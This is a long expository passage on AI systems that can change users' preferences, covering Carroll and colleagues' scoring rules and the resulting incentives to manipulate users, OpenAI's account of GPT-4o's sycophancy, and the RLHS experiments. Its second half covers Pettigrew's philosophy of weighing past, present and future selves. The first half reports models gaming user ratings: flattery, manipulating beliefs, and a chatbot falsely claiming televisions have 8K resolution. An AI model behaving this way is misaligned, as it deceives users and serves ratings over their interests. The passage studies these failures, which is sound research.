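- Initial rule: r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₀, 1) + … + r(θ₀, n − 1)
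- Final rule: r(θₙ, 0) + r(θₙ, 1) + … + r(θₙ, n − 1)

### When each self scores its own moment

The real-time rule counts only now-for-now preferences. It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this rule. Such a system is usually scored on engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

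Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, but that theory also changes the preferences Bob scores by, so the system gains 100 points for each later one.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if the system always shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Total if it does nothing | +10 | +20 | +30 |

Influencing Bob gives the higher total from the third step on, and its lead then grows by 90 points a step. The total includes natural Bob's objection, but a few steps in which influenced Bob is content outweigh it.

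One could argue that −100 understates how strongly natural Bob objects, because if he dreads years of believing in conspiracies, his score should become more negative as the number of steps grows. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would let natural Bob set his score in response to influenced Bob's. Influenced Bob could do the same, and the two would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other forever.

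The real-time rule can also go wrong when the selves agree. Suppose natural Bob gives 10 to being left alone and 5 to being influenced, while influenced Bob, who is cheerful about everything, gives 100 and 95. Both prefer that the system leave him alone. But leaving him alone earns 20 over two steps, while influencing him once and then stopping earns 5 + 100 = 105. The system scores higher by influencing Bob because his influenced self gives higher ratings.

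Our reaction to Bob's case depends on the story as well as the numbers. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers but a different story. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants them, even for times when she is tired again. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, at least occasionally. A rule based only on the scores and transitions can't do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

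### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's system gains nothing from influence if it plans only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long planning horizons under the real-time rule. It covers cases with these features:

- The number of states is finite, and actions have certain effects.
- The person has two possible reward functions, one original and one influenced.
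- A particular action, available in some state that the system can reach, changes the person from the original to the influenced one, and the change is permanent.
- After the change, some policy earns more per step in the long run than any policy can earn without it.

In every such case, all the best policies influence the person if the horizon is long enough, because bringing about the change loses a fixed number of points, while the benefit grows with every step. If the change loses 500 points and then earns two extra points a step, the gain makes up for the loss after 250 steps.

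The theorem does not show that the influence is bad, since a tutor who gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics could also satisfy its conditions. It also does not show that training will find these policies. Because it compares the two selves' scores directly, the higher score may only mean that one self scores more generously. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the same reasoning explains his case.

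A short horizon does not remove the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a news site can show clickbait, which gets more immediate engagement but makes readers lose trust in its recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click always shows clickbait to readers who still trust it. One that plans further ahead shows real news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because losing trust can no longer reduce later engagement. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make users addicted, though they consider it an open question whether existing recommenders do this.

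In an example in the appendix, influence scores higher than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 on the third and one point less on each step after that. With a horizon of two to five steps, influence is possible but scores lower than doing nothing. It scores higher from six to fifteen steps and lower again from sixteen. A developer who lengthened the horizon from three steps to ten to stop one kind of influence could introduce this one.

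All of this depends on a comparison with doing nothing. In the paper, a rule creates an incentive for influence if, under every policy that is best by that rule, the person's reward function develops differently than it would without the system. This includes unintended side effects. The definition also requires specifying what counts as doing nothing, which is hard for a news site that has to show something. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary.

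### When the first self scores everything

Under the initial rule, the system gains nothing by making someone easier to please, because the later self's scores don't count. An AI that kept using Armstrong's January utility function through March would follow this rule. Carroll and colleagues also see this rule in a common proposal to learn a model of someone's preferences first and then train an AI system to do well by that model over long interactions.

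The initial rule leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. If something else brings him back to his natural state, the system will convert him again, because it still scores every outcome by the preferences he started with. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, which means that the system acts to keep a person's reward function as it was, or keeps serving that function after the person has changed. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

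Lock-in can also prevent someone from trying new things. The paper describes a cooking game in which a robot and a player make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and the player grows fonder of whichever job she does. At first she cares only about plates. Under the initial rule, the robot has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in the pot, even when it would help them score, because she might start to like it. Under the real-time rule, the robot has a reason to push her toward onions. It could block the plates until she gives in and carries onions, because once she likes that job, she can enjoy it three times per soup instead of once.

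Periodically updating the model of a person's preferences would not necessarily help. A conspiracy theorist who is asked again will probably say that he wants more conspiracy theories, and the new model will match the old one.

The initial rule can even reward a system for moving someone away from the preferences it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he is a poet he hates it. The best policy under the initial rule is still to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, because his initial preferences favor it. His later preferences score each step of this life at −10, or −1,000 over a hundred steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that this score could be arbitrarily low, because the later Derek's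 misery doesn't change the total under his initial preferences.

Derek's case is less clear than Bob's because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. Someone who admires that ambition could say that the assistant helped him. But initial Derek accepted the risk of unhappiness without having experienced it, and the rule gives the later Derek, who does experience it, no way to stop.

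### When the last self scores everything

People often understand an experience better once it is over, which is the main argument for the final rule. The difficulty is that the system helps to determine who will be there at the end. With Bob, influence pays even over a single step. It leaves behind a Bob who gives the step +100, while inaction leaves behind one who gives it +10. Here are the totals over three steps when he starts in his natural state:

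| | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time rule | +100 | +30 |
| Initial rule | −300 | +30 |
| Final rule | +300 | +30 |

Natural Bob's objection at least lowers the total under the real-time rule, but it has no effect under the final rule because natural Bob no longer exists by then.

### Five other rules

The remaining rules in the paper try to limit influence or to find a better judge.

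| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | At each step, the selves the person would probably have had if the system had done nothing | Without the system Derek would have stayed ambitious, so it still pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The self living through each step, but the system may not alter how the person changes | It forbids good influence, such as teaching, and allows only inaction in most of the examples |
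| Myopic | The current self, for the next step only | It shows clickbait, and it keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |
| Privileged | One self that the designer considers the right one | The designer has to know which self that is, and serving it may still change the person into someone else |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become | It often allows only inaction |

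Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is one version of the privileged rule, and Evans and colleagues' correction for temptation is another. Carroll and colleagues do not object to this rule if the designer picks well, but they doubt that anyone can do so in complicated settings.

They propose their own rule, unambiguous desirability, which works in two stages. First, the system calculates each policy's expected total by the standards of every self the person could reach. A policy passes if its total is at least as high as inaction's by every self's standards. The system then chooses a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

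This rule doesn't require deciding which self is right, and it permits influence if all the selves approve, but any one self can veto a policy. Each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, influenced Bob's total rises by 200 and natural Bob's falls by 110. Natural Bob therefore vetoes any policy that ever shows him one, which leaves only inaction. Diana's numbers are the same, so her trainer may never nudge her.

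Under this rule, every self that some policy could produce has a veto, including selves that nobody would want to produce. Suppose an assistant could persuade a woman that her heart pills are poison. The version of her who believed this would be one of her reachable selves and would veto reminders to take the pills. That veto would count even if the assistant never tried to persuade her. An assistant with more influence over people could produce more such selves, so the rule would let it do less for them.

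Passing the test does not guarantee that the person will feel better off either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The new rule selects this policy because each possible Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But Charlie is now anxious and still falls short of his target, and he scores his days at −5, down from −1. Each possible Charlie compares the two policies with his own level of anxiety held fixed, so the comparison leaves out the anxiety that the policy creates.

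### Ratings given straight after a reply

Chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies that people rate more highly. According to Carroll and colleagues, RLHF resembles their final rule because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. It also fits their myopic rule when the training treats each reply separately and ignores its effects on later ones.

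An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT was using, demonstrated the risk in practice in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

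Tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

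OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably made matters worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and promised training changes to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its later account, OpenAI adds that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch, even when the measurements look good.

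This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because several changes happened at once. OpenAI's staff judged the behaviour unacceptable, but the account includes no information on whether the users who had liked the replies regretted them a month later. The episode is therefore good evidence that what users immediately approve of can differ from what a developer is aiming for, but weaker evidence that it differs from what users want later.

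### Ratings given after the consequences are known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked whether people would rate a chatbot differently once they knew the results of its advice. In their main setting, an online shop, a customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses one of three products or none. The chatbot can see all the specifications, but the customer has to ask about them.

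A number called true utility measures the result. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase does not meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who pays $1,200 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $900 scores 0.75.

The researchers trained one version of a chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation. For the other version, they simulated the customer's decision and its outcome, then collected a rating from an evaluator who knew that outcome. A larger language model played the customers and evaluators during training. With one training method, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility fell to −0.71, far worse than if every customer had bought nothing. The chatbot trained on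 simulated hindsight had a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18.

Next the researchers tested two chatbots, trained by a different method, on 200 people recruited online. Each person talked to one chatbot and rated it, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return their purchase, which gave the researchers a measure of regret.

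| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claims that two of the televisions have 8K resolution, while the other correctly says that none of them do.

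Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot's ability to raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic about a product. It can't raise a hindsight rating this way, because the simulator predicts what happens to the customer without relying on the chatbot's claims. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them through what it says. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

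They also prove that as the simulation runs further into the future, ratings get closer to those an evaluator with unlimited hindsight would give. The gap shrinks exponentially if people discount later rewards at a constant rate. Suppose each step is worth nine-tenths as much as the one before and rewards range from 0 to 1. The unseen future could then shift a comparison by up to 9 points with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps, and less than 0.05 after 50.

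The proof assumes that the person's preferences never change, and the experiment kept them fixed by assigning each participant a requirement. Only their information changed, as it did for the diner who ordered mussels. A chatbot could also get good hindsight ratings by persuading a customer that resolution doesn't matter. She would then be content with a television she would originally have rejected, and her rating would reward the chatbot for persuading her, just as the final rule rewards converting Bob. Hindsight ratings therefore work well against false promises, but not against a system that can change what people want.

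### Training on preferences from different dates

Companies often collect ratings over months or years and then train on all of them together. Ordinary methods treat any changes of mind in the data as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt a popular method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of replies where someone has marked the better one. Their version gives each pair a weight that depends on its age:

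weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the date of the rating, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In several of the experiments γ is 0.95, so a rating from the latest step has a weight of 1, one from ten steps earlier has 0.60, and one from fifty steps earlier has 0.08. The weights for the latest hundred steps add up to about 20, the same as twenty steps at full weight.

To test the method, they created datasets in which preferences change over 100 steps and asked the trained models to predict the preferences at step 101. In one dataset, the simulated public's survey answers gradually shift from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The new method predicted more than 60 per cent of the comparisons correctly, against about 55 per cent for the ordinary methods. In other datasets, an automated judge with different standards takes over part-way through. When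 the takeover was late and changed most of the ratings, the new method was ahead by as much as 20 per cent. When preferences did not change, the new and ordinary methods were about equally accurate.

All the changes in these datasets were artificial, and none of the datasets followed a real person over time. For one group of tests, Son and colleagues also set γ with a formula that uses the date of the change. The formula gives about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer with real ratings would not know that date, though in a simpler simulation the final accuracy was much the same for any γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

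Allowing for change also takes more data. Son and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as the inverse fourth root of the number of ratings. Standard guarantees that assume fixed preferences use the inverse square root. Going by these guarantees, halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as much data if preferences may drift, compared with four times if they are fixed.

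Son and colleagues place their method closest to two of the eight rules. It resembles the privileged rule because it treats present preferences as the ones that matter. It also resembles the initial rule because the finished model stays the same while its users go on changing. The weights depend only on dates, so the method discounts a considered opinion from last year as heavily as a passing mood recorded that same week. If an assistant has been shaping its users' tastes in the meantime, the method gives the most weight to the ratings the assistant has influenced most.

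An assistant with a memory faces this choice for each user separately. It may have notes from January and a conflicting request from March. If it acts on the notes, it follows the initial rule, and if it lets each new request replace them, it comes closer to the real-time rule. Remembering someone for months is different from planning months ahead, and a developer could give an assistant a long memory while still training it one reply at a time. Even so, a system that has learned to please users can draw on what it remembers about them to do so. OpenAI reported that users' stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they did so in general.

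## Weighing past, present and future selves in one decision

An assistant with Alice's January notes and her March request could give some weight to both. Pettigrew proposes that people do this for themselves when a decision will outlast their present values. He treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. The self who exists now chooses for the whole group and then hands over to the next.

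In his blog post, Pettigrew connects this picture with David Hume, with some readings of the Buddhist doctrine of non-self, and with feminist philosophers such as Jean Grimshaw and Seyla Benhabib, who doubted that people have the unified self that liberal ideas of autonomy assume. One can do the calculation without accepting the picture, but some of his claims about past selves depend on it.

### A weighted average of utilities

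Suppose for now that a person knows how her life will go under each option. Pettigrew takes the utility that each of her selves in that life gives to it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds the results:

utility of a life = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The weights add up to 1. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she does this for every possible life and averages the results according to how likely she now thinks each life is. Her other selves' beliefs get no separate weight, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs should already reflect whatever she can learn from the others. Values are different because if one member of a group chooses for everyone by her own values alone, the others can complain of unfairness, however well informed she is.

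His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. At present she values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work would frustrate her, because it leaves very little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, so she expects that it would suit her once she had settled in. Suppose her selves give the two careers these utilities, and w is the weight of her present self:

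| | Present self | Later self | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police work | 3 | 7 | 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w |
| Conservation work | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Police work wins if 7 − 4w is greater than 6, which means w is below 1/4. It scores 6.6 when w is 0.1 and 5 when w is 0.5.

The later self is a police officer in the first row and a conservation officer in the second. The calculation leaves out what the police officer would think of conservation work, because she will never exist if Aneri chooses conservation. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the paper that inspired Pettigrew's title, the philosopher Krister Bykvist defended leaving out such opinions. In his example, a person knows that he will wish he were single if he marries, and wish he were married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that how someone would have felt about a life he never leads should not affect which life he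 chooses.

Pettigrew defends averaging on the grounds that a group's view should be no further from its members' views than necessary. In one example, Omar gives the cinema a utility of 3 and darts 6, Pepijn gives them 8 and 9, and Quentin gives them 6 and 3. A group view of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be needlessly far from all three, since raising the utility of darts to 4 would bring it closer to each of them. Pettigrew shows that, under certain assumptions about how to measure closeness, any group view that isn't a weighted average of the members' views can be moved closer to all of them, and that no weighted average can. The argument doesn't determine the weights, and even a weight of 1 for the present self and 0 for all the others counts as a weighted average.

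### Three simpler answers

Before averaging the utilities of a person's different selves, Pettigrew considers whether they need to be combined at all, since the person's values may never really change. Pettigrew accepts this account of Erik, who wants enjoyment from theme parks at every age.

It works less well for Aneri, because it is hard to name one thing she values throughout. The best candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time. On that view, we should judge each moment of a life by the preferences of the self living through it, as the real-time rule does for Bob. Aneri should then join the police, because 7 is more than 6, even if her present self gave police work −1,000. Pettigrew thinks this pays too little attention to what she values now. He adds the case of Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel. She doesn't enjoy writing, and she knows she will stop caring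 about the book once it exists. She will never have what she wants while she wants it, yet writing the novel seems perfectly rational.

A second answer is that people should act on their meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to this, and it suits Giang, who wishes he valued frivolity a little more. But meta-preferences can change too. Someone may be glad today that she prefers a childless life, and just as glad in ten years that she prefers being a parent. If she appeals to a third level of preferences, that may change as well. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher level should always take priority. A man who watches reality television and wishes he preferred Handel could try to change his taste, or he could give up the snobbery behind that wish.

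According to the third answer, some outcomes are objectively better than others, and a person's values are her estimates of how good they are. Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and thinking about joining the army. She believes an army career is worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, so she values it at 5. By 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other, and will value the career at 8.2 or 1.8. The average of those is 5, so her present estimate already takes account of everything she expects to learn, and she has no conflict with her later selves. Fernando does conflict with his later selves, because he knows which way his view of charity will move. On this theory, he has to decide how much to learn from a later self who disagrees with him.

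Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively worse than others, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the theory needs a complete scale, one that fixes exactly how much better or worse self-direction is than conformity, and he finds it very hard to believe that such a scale exists. Someone who does believe it can treat the whole problem as one about evidence and doesn't need his weights.

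### Putting two selves on one scale

The result for Aneri assumes that the police officer's 7 and the present self's 6 are on the same scale. The usual way to measure utility does not guarantee this. It starts from the best and worst outcomes a person can think of, which might be assigned 10 and 0. If she would be equally happy with conservation work for certain or with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, conservation work gets 6. The choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A self's utilities would represent her preferences equally well if we multiplied them all by the same positive number or added the same number to them all.

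| Change to the police officer's utilities | Her utility for police work | Police work wins if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1/4 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| Add 2 | 9 | 0.5 |

The police officer would accept exactly the same gambles in all three rows, so Aneri can't use those choices to decide which row is right. In a group with fixed members, adding 2 to all of one member's numbers, as the last row does, would not change how the options rank, because every option would rise equally. But the police officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so the addition raises only police work. Pettigrew concludes that a person has to fix both the size of the unit and the zero point before she can combine her selves' numbers.

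The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised the problem of comparing utilities between selves in 2015, and economists have long faced it when comparing different people. One of their solutions sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Suppose Aneri's two careers are the only outcomes, and as a police officer she would rank conservation work lower. If her present self has weight w, police work scores 1 − w and conservation work scores 1, so conservation wins whenever w is above 0. These scores leave out the fact that police work would suit her as an officer slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Pettigrew's own objection concerns Michael, who keeps imagining worse things that could happen. Each new horror becomes his 0 and raises his utility for everything above it, including lemon ice cream, even though imagining horrors doesn't make ice cream more valuable to him.

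The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in other people's places. Applied to her own life, this would require Aneri to judge whether it is better to be her present self doing conservation work or her later self in the police. Such judgments are hardest in the cases that matter most, since some experiences, such as having a child, change people in ways they cannot imagine beforehand, as L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014).

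Another approach, which Jacob Ross proposed for comparing moral theories, looks for something that both selves value equally. A day with chocolate ice cream doesn't qualify, even though joining the police is unlikely to change how Aneri feels about ice cream, because it is also a day in one of the two careers. The officer knows which career she has and likes it better than Aneri likes either option now, so the day is worth more to her than it was before. The difference in value between a day with chocolate and the same day with vanilla stays the same. That fixes the size of the unit, which would rule out multiplying her utilities by 1.5 but not adding 2 to them.

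Pettigrew therefore asks people to compare how much their utility for an outcome has changed with the gap between their old utilities for two outcomes. Suppose Aneri used to give police work a utility of 3 and unemployment −1, a gap of 4. If she judges that police work has risen in her estimation by as much as that gap, its new utility on the old scale is 7. A second comparison of this kind, about another outcome, fixes the rest of the scale. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such judgements.

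The officer could perhaps make them from memory, but Aneri has to choose before she becomes the officer. Projection bias may lead her to underestimate how much her values will change. If Aneri predicted only half of the rise from 3 to 7, she would expect the officer to give police work 5, and police work would lose under any weights. Pettigrew would have her treat her future utility as another uncertain fact and estimate it from evidence, such as the reports of people who joined. Paul replies that someone who decides a major part of her life by other people's reports, against her own sense of what matters, is no longer choosing authentically. This loss of authenticity matters, but a person who ignores the reports has to rely on a guess that is probably biased towards staying as she is.

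### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks that rationality mostly leaves open how much weight a person gives her past, present and future selves, and he offers considerations instead of a formula. In his blog post, he adds that she has something like a moral duty to give her future selves some weight because her decision affects them, though she may give her present self somewhat more.

The result of giving each self equal weight depends on how we count selves, so equal weighting is less neutral than it looks. If Aneri has two selves, one before her values change and one after, then w is 1/2 and she should choose conservation. If each of her forty years in the police counts as a separate self, w is 1/41 and police work scores higher, at about 6.9. Moreno's usage, in which a self lasts as long as its values do, gives the first answer. Someone who thinks forty years of satisfaction should count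 for more than one year will prefer the second.

Pettigrew has a different objection to requiring equal weights. A person may share few memories, beliefs or values with the self she will be in fifty years. If she had to give that self as much weight as her present one, her own decisions would feel imposed by a stranger. Peter Railton described a similar problem for utilitarianism, which asks people to weigh strangers' interests equally with their own. In ethics, one can answer that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this answer fails when the decision concerns only the person making it, so equal weights are allowed but not required. This is in tension with his appeal to duties. If Aneri owes something to the woman she will be in fifty years, it matters to that woman whether she gets her share, even if Aneri finds giving it alienating.

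Parfit's work suggests how to favour some selves over others without being arbitrary. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that an immediate pleasure and a later one can differ only in how much pleasure they contain, so preferring the nearer one is like thinking that nearby objects are larger. Pettigrew points out that the common reply, that we might not live to enjoy the later pleasure, explains very little. For it to explain why someone prefers one block of chocolate today to two next week, he would have to think he had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week. Parfit's explanation is that we share more memories, beliefs, hopes and traits of character with our near-future selves than with our distant ones, and that it is reasonable to care more about selves with whom we have a closer psychological connection, just as we care more about friends than strangers.

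Pettigrew includes shared values among these connections, which makes large changes harder to justify. Suppose Aneri gives a later self who has her present values as much weight as she gives herself now, and a later self with different values half as much. For police work, her present self then gets a weight of 2/3 and her later self 1/3, and the score falls to about 4.3. Conservation work still scores 6, since both selves in that life give it 6. This may be sensible caution or just loyalty to her current values, depending on whether the change would be an improvement, which the degree of connection doesn't measure.

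Michael Slote suggests in *Goods and Virtues* (1983) that some periods of life matter more than others. He compares two politicians who do equal good in the same office. One reaches it late, after years of failure, and dies in post, while the other reaches it young and soon loses it permanently. Slote expects us to think the first man more fortunate. He also thinks we take success and failure in the prime of life more seriously than those in childhood. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper objects that timing may not be what matters. If humans reached their full powers between the ages of two and five, as dogs do, we might care most about what they achieved at that age. Piper also mentions the common belief that mathematicians peak before thirty and historians after fifty.

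Slote also defends preferring what comes later simply because it comes later. Piper doubts that young people in our society favour the experiences of old age, and says that if they did, that might only show that they are irrational. Her criticism doesn't undermine a more useful idea, which is to weight a self by how fully its abilities have developed. That wouldn't settle Aneri's case, because both of her selves are adults with careers. In Fernando's case it would favour the present self only if retirement were going to weaken his judgement, and his wish to help his children is no evidence that it will.

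### Whether shifting weights make a person exploitable

Weighting selves by their connection to the present one produces preference reversals much like those of present bias. Connection fades quickly at first, because most of what is in a person's mind now will be gone within the hour, and more slowly later, because what survives for a year is mainly lasting memories and traits. So a woman may choose a smaller pleasure today over a larger one next year, even though ten years earlier she would have preferred to wait.

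Arif Ahmed objected in 2018 that anyone who discounts like this can lose money for nothing, and is therefore irrational. The objection threatens Pettigrew's whole method, since a person who always gives extra weight to her present self will change her mind as later selves become the present one. Suppose Aneri joins the police and can choose a post with some autonomy or a strict one. As a trainee she values the autonomous post at 8 and the strict one at 4, and as an established officer she will value them at 3 and 7. Whichever self is making the decision gets a weight of 0.6, and the other gets 0.4.

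| | Post with autonomy | Strict post |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the trainee decides | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Score when the officer decides | 5.0 | 5.8 |

If she has the strict post by default, she might pay £50 as a trainee to switch to the other one and another £50 as an officer to switch back, which would leave her with the strict post and £100 poorer.

Ahmed's original argument assumes that a rational person discounts the future in the same way on every date, which Halevy calls time invariance. Pettigrew rejects this assumption. He gives the example of a woman on the day her child is born, who may be more closely connected than usual to the self she will be tomorrow because she will remember so much of the day. But he accepts that many days are alike, and that people who discount in Parfit's way will often be exploitable.

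His main reply is that being exploitable does not make someone irrational. Aneri loses money only if somebody makes her those two offers in that order, and she has no reason to expect that. It is irrational to choose an option that is sure to leave you worse off than another, but her preferences are not an option of that kind, because no other preferences would serve her better in every situation. If she had gone on wanting autonomy, she would have saved the second £50 but spent her career in a post that her actual later self dislikes. If she had wanted the strict post from the start, she would have saved £100, but only by having preferences that her trainee self does not share.

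This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it is less reassuring where such pairs of offers are common, as they are for people who pay for a tattoo and later pay more to have it removed. Someone who expects both offers has a reason to consider both before she makes the first payment, even if changing her mind would be rational.

### Preferences a person has given up

So far Aneri's past selves have had no weight. The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought this was right for everyone. He remarked in 1992 that we would find it strange for a person to decide what to do for himself partly by what he wanted ten years ago. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Nobody planning for the boy's lifetime well-being would book the ride. Brandt used such cases against the view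 that we should maximise the satisfaction of people's desires, since that view seems unable to explain why past desires like the boy's don't count.

Hare asked a similar question about himself. As a small boy he had wanted to drive trains. If someone had offered him the job at 18, when he was a classical scholar, should his old ambition have counted at all? Parfit's case is harder to dismiss. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. Most people who plan an afternoon swim, by contrast, would happily drop the plan if they no longer felt like it. Because Parfit's desire had no such condition, losing it did not cancel it in the same way.

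Brandt's claim gives every past self a weight of zero in every decision, so Pettigrew needs only one exception to refute it. He first considers an example that Brandt attributes to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill, a proud atheist all his adult life, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he should not call one, which suggests that his past values count. Brandt answers that Bill's new wish is not "ideal" and that we can ignore it. But Brandt ignores Bill's past values too, so nothing would be left to decide the matter.

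Pettigrew thinks instead that Bill still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. To test this, he imagines Brenda, a lifelong atheist who is converted over several days by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. If she asks for a priest, we are much more inclined than in Bill's case to think it would be acceptable for her to have one. So the feeling that Bill should refuse the priest doesn't depend on giving weight to the past.

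The exception Pettigrew defends rests on gratitude. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but knows that her grandmother, who has since died, wanted her to go. Nobody would criticise Roshni for letting her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Blandine's earlier selves similarly gave up time with friends to practise and study, which helped her win a place to study physics. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to their love of music. He also defends a duty to do so, on the principle that anyone who has justly benefited from another person's sacrifices must give some weight to that person's preferences. The duty is stronger when the sacrifice was larger, and weaker when the beneficiary could not refuse the benefit.

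Giving a past self a little weight may not change the decision. Suppose Blandine's past self gives music 9 and physics 2, while her present and future selves both give music 5 and physics 7. If the past self's weight is p and the other two share the rest, music scores 5 + 4p and physics scores 7 − 5p, so music wins only if p is above 2/9. Roshni was nearly undecided, so a much smaller weight would be enough to sway her.

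The political philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this type, arguing that a man who throws books into people's houses can't then demand payment for them. Pettigrew replies that a duty can exist even if nobody may enforce it, and that systems of private property also impose duties on people who never agreed to them. He also imagines kidnapped people who take turns making all the group's decisions, and says that whoever is in charge should consider what the others want, whether or not they have sacrificed anything. Applied to selves, this argument seems to favor future selves more than past ones, because past selves have already had their turn.

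The principle is further restricted to sacrifices, which Pettigrew distinguishes from investments because he doesn't want people to create duties by doing unrequested favours. If Nat helps Neil in order to put him in his debt, Nat has made an investment, and Neil owes him nothing. Likewise, Blandine made a sacrifice if she practised so that her later self could choose freely. But if she practised in order to become a musician, that was an investment, and her later self has no duty to provide the return she hoped for. So the young Blandine who cared only about music has a weaker claim than one who wanted to keep her options open, although one would expect her claim to be the stronger. Parfit's young poet and Hare's small boy also have no claim on this ground, unless they gave something up for the men they became.

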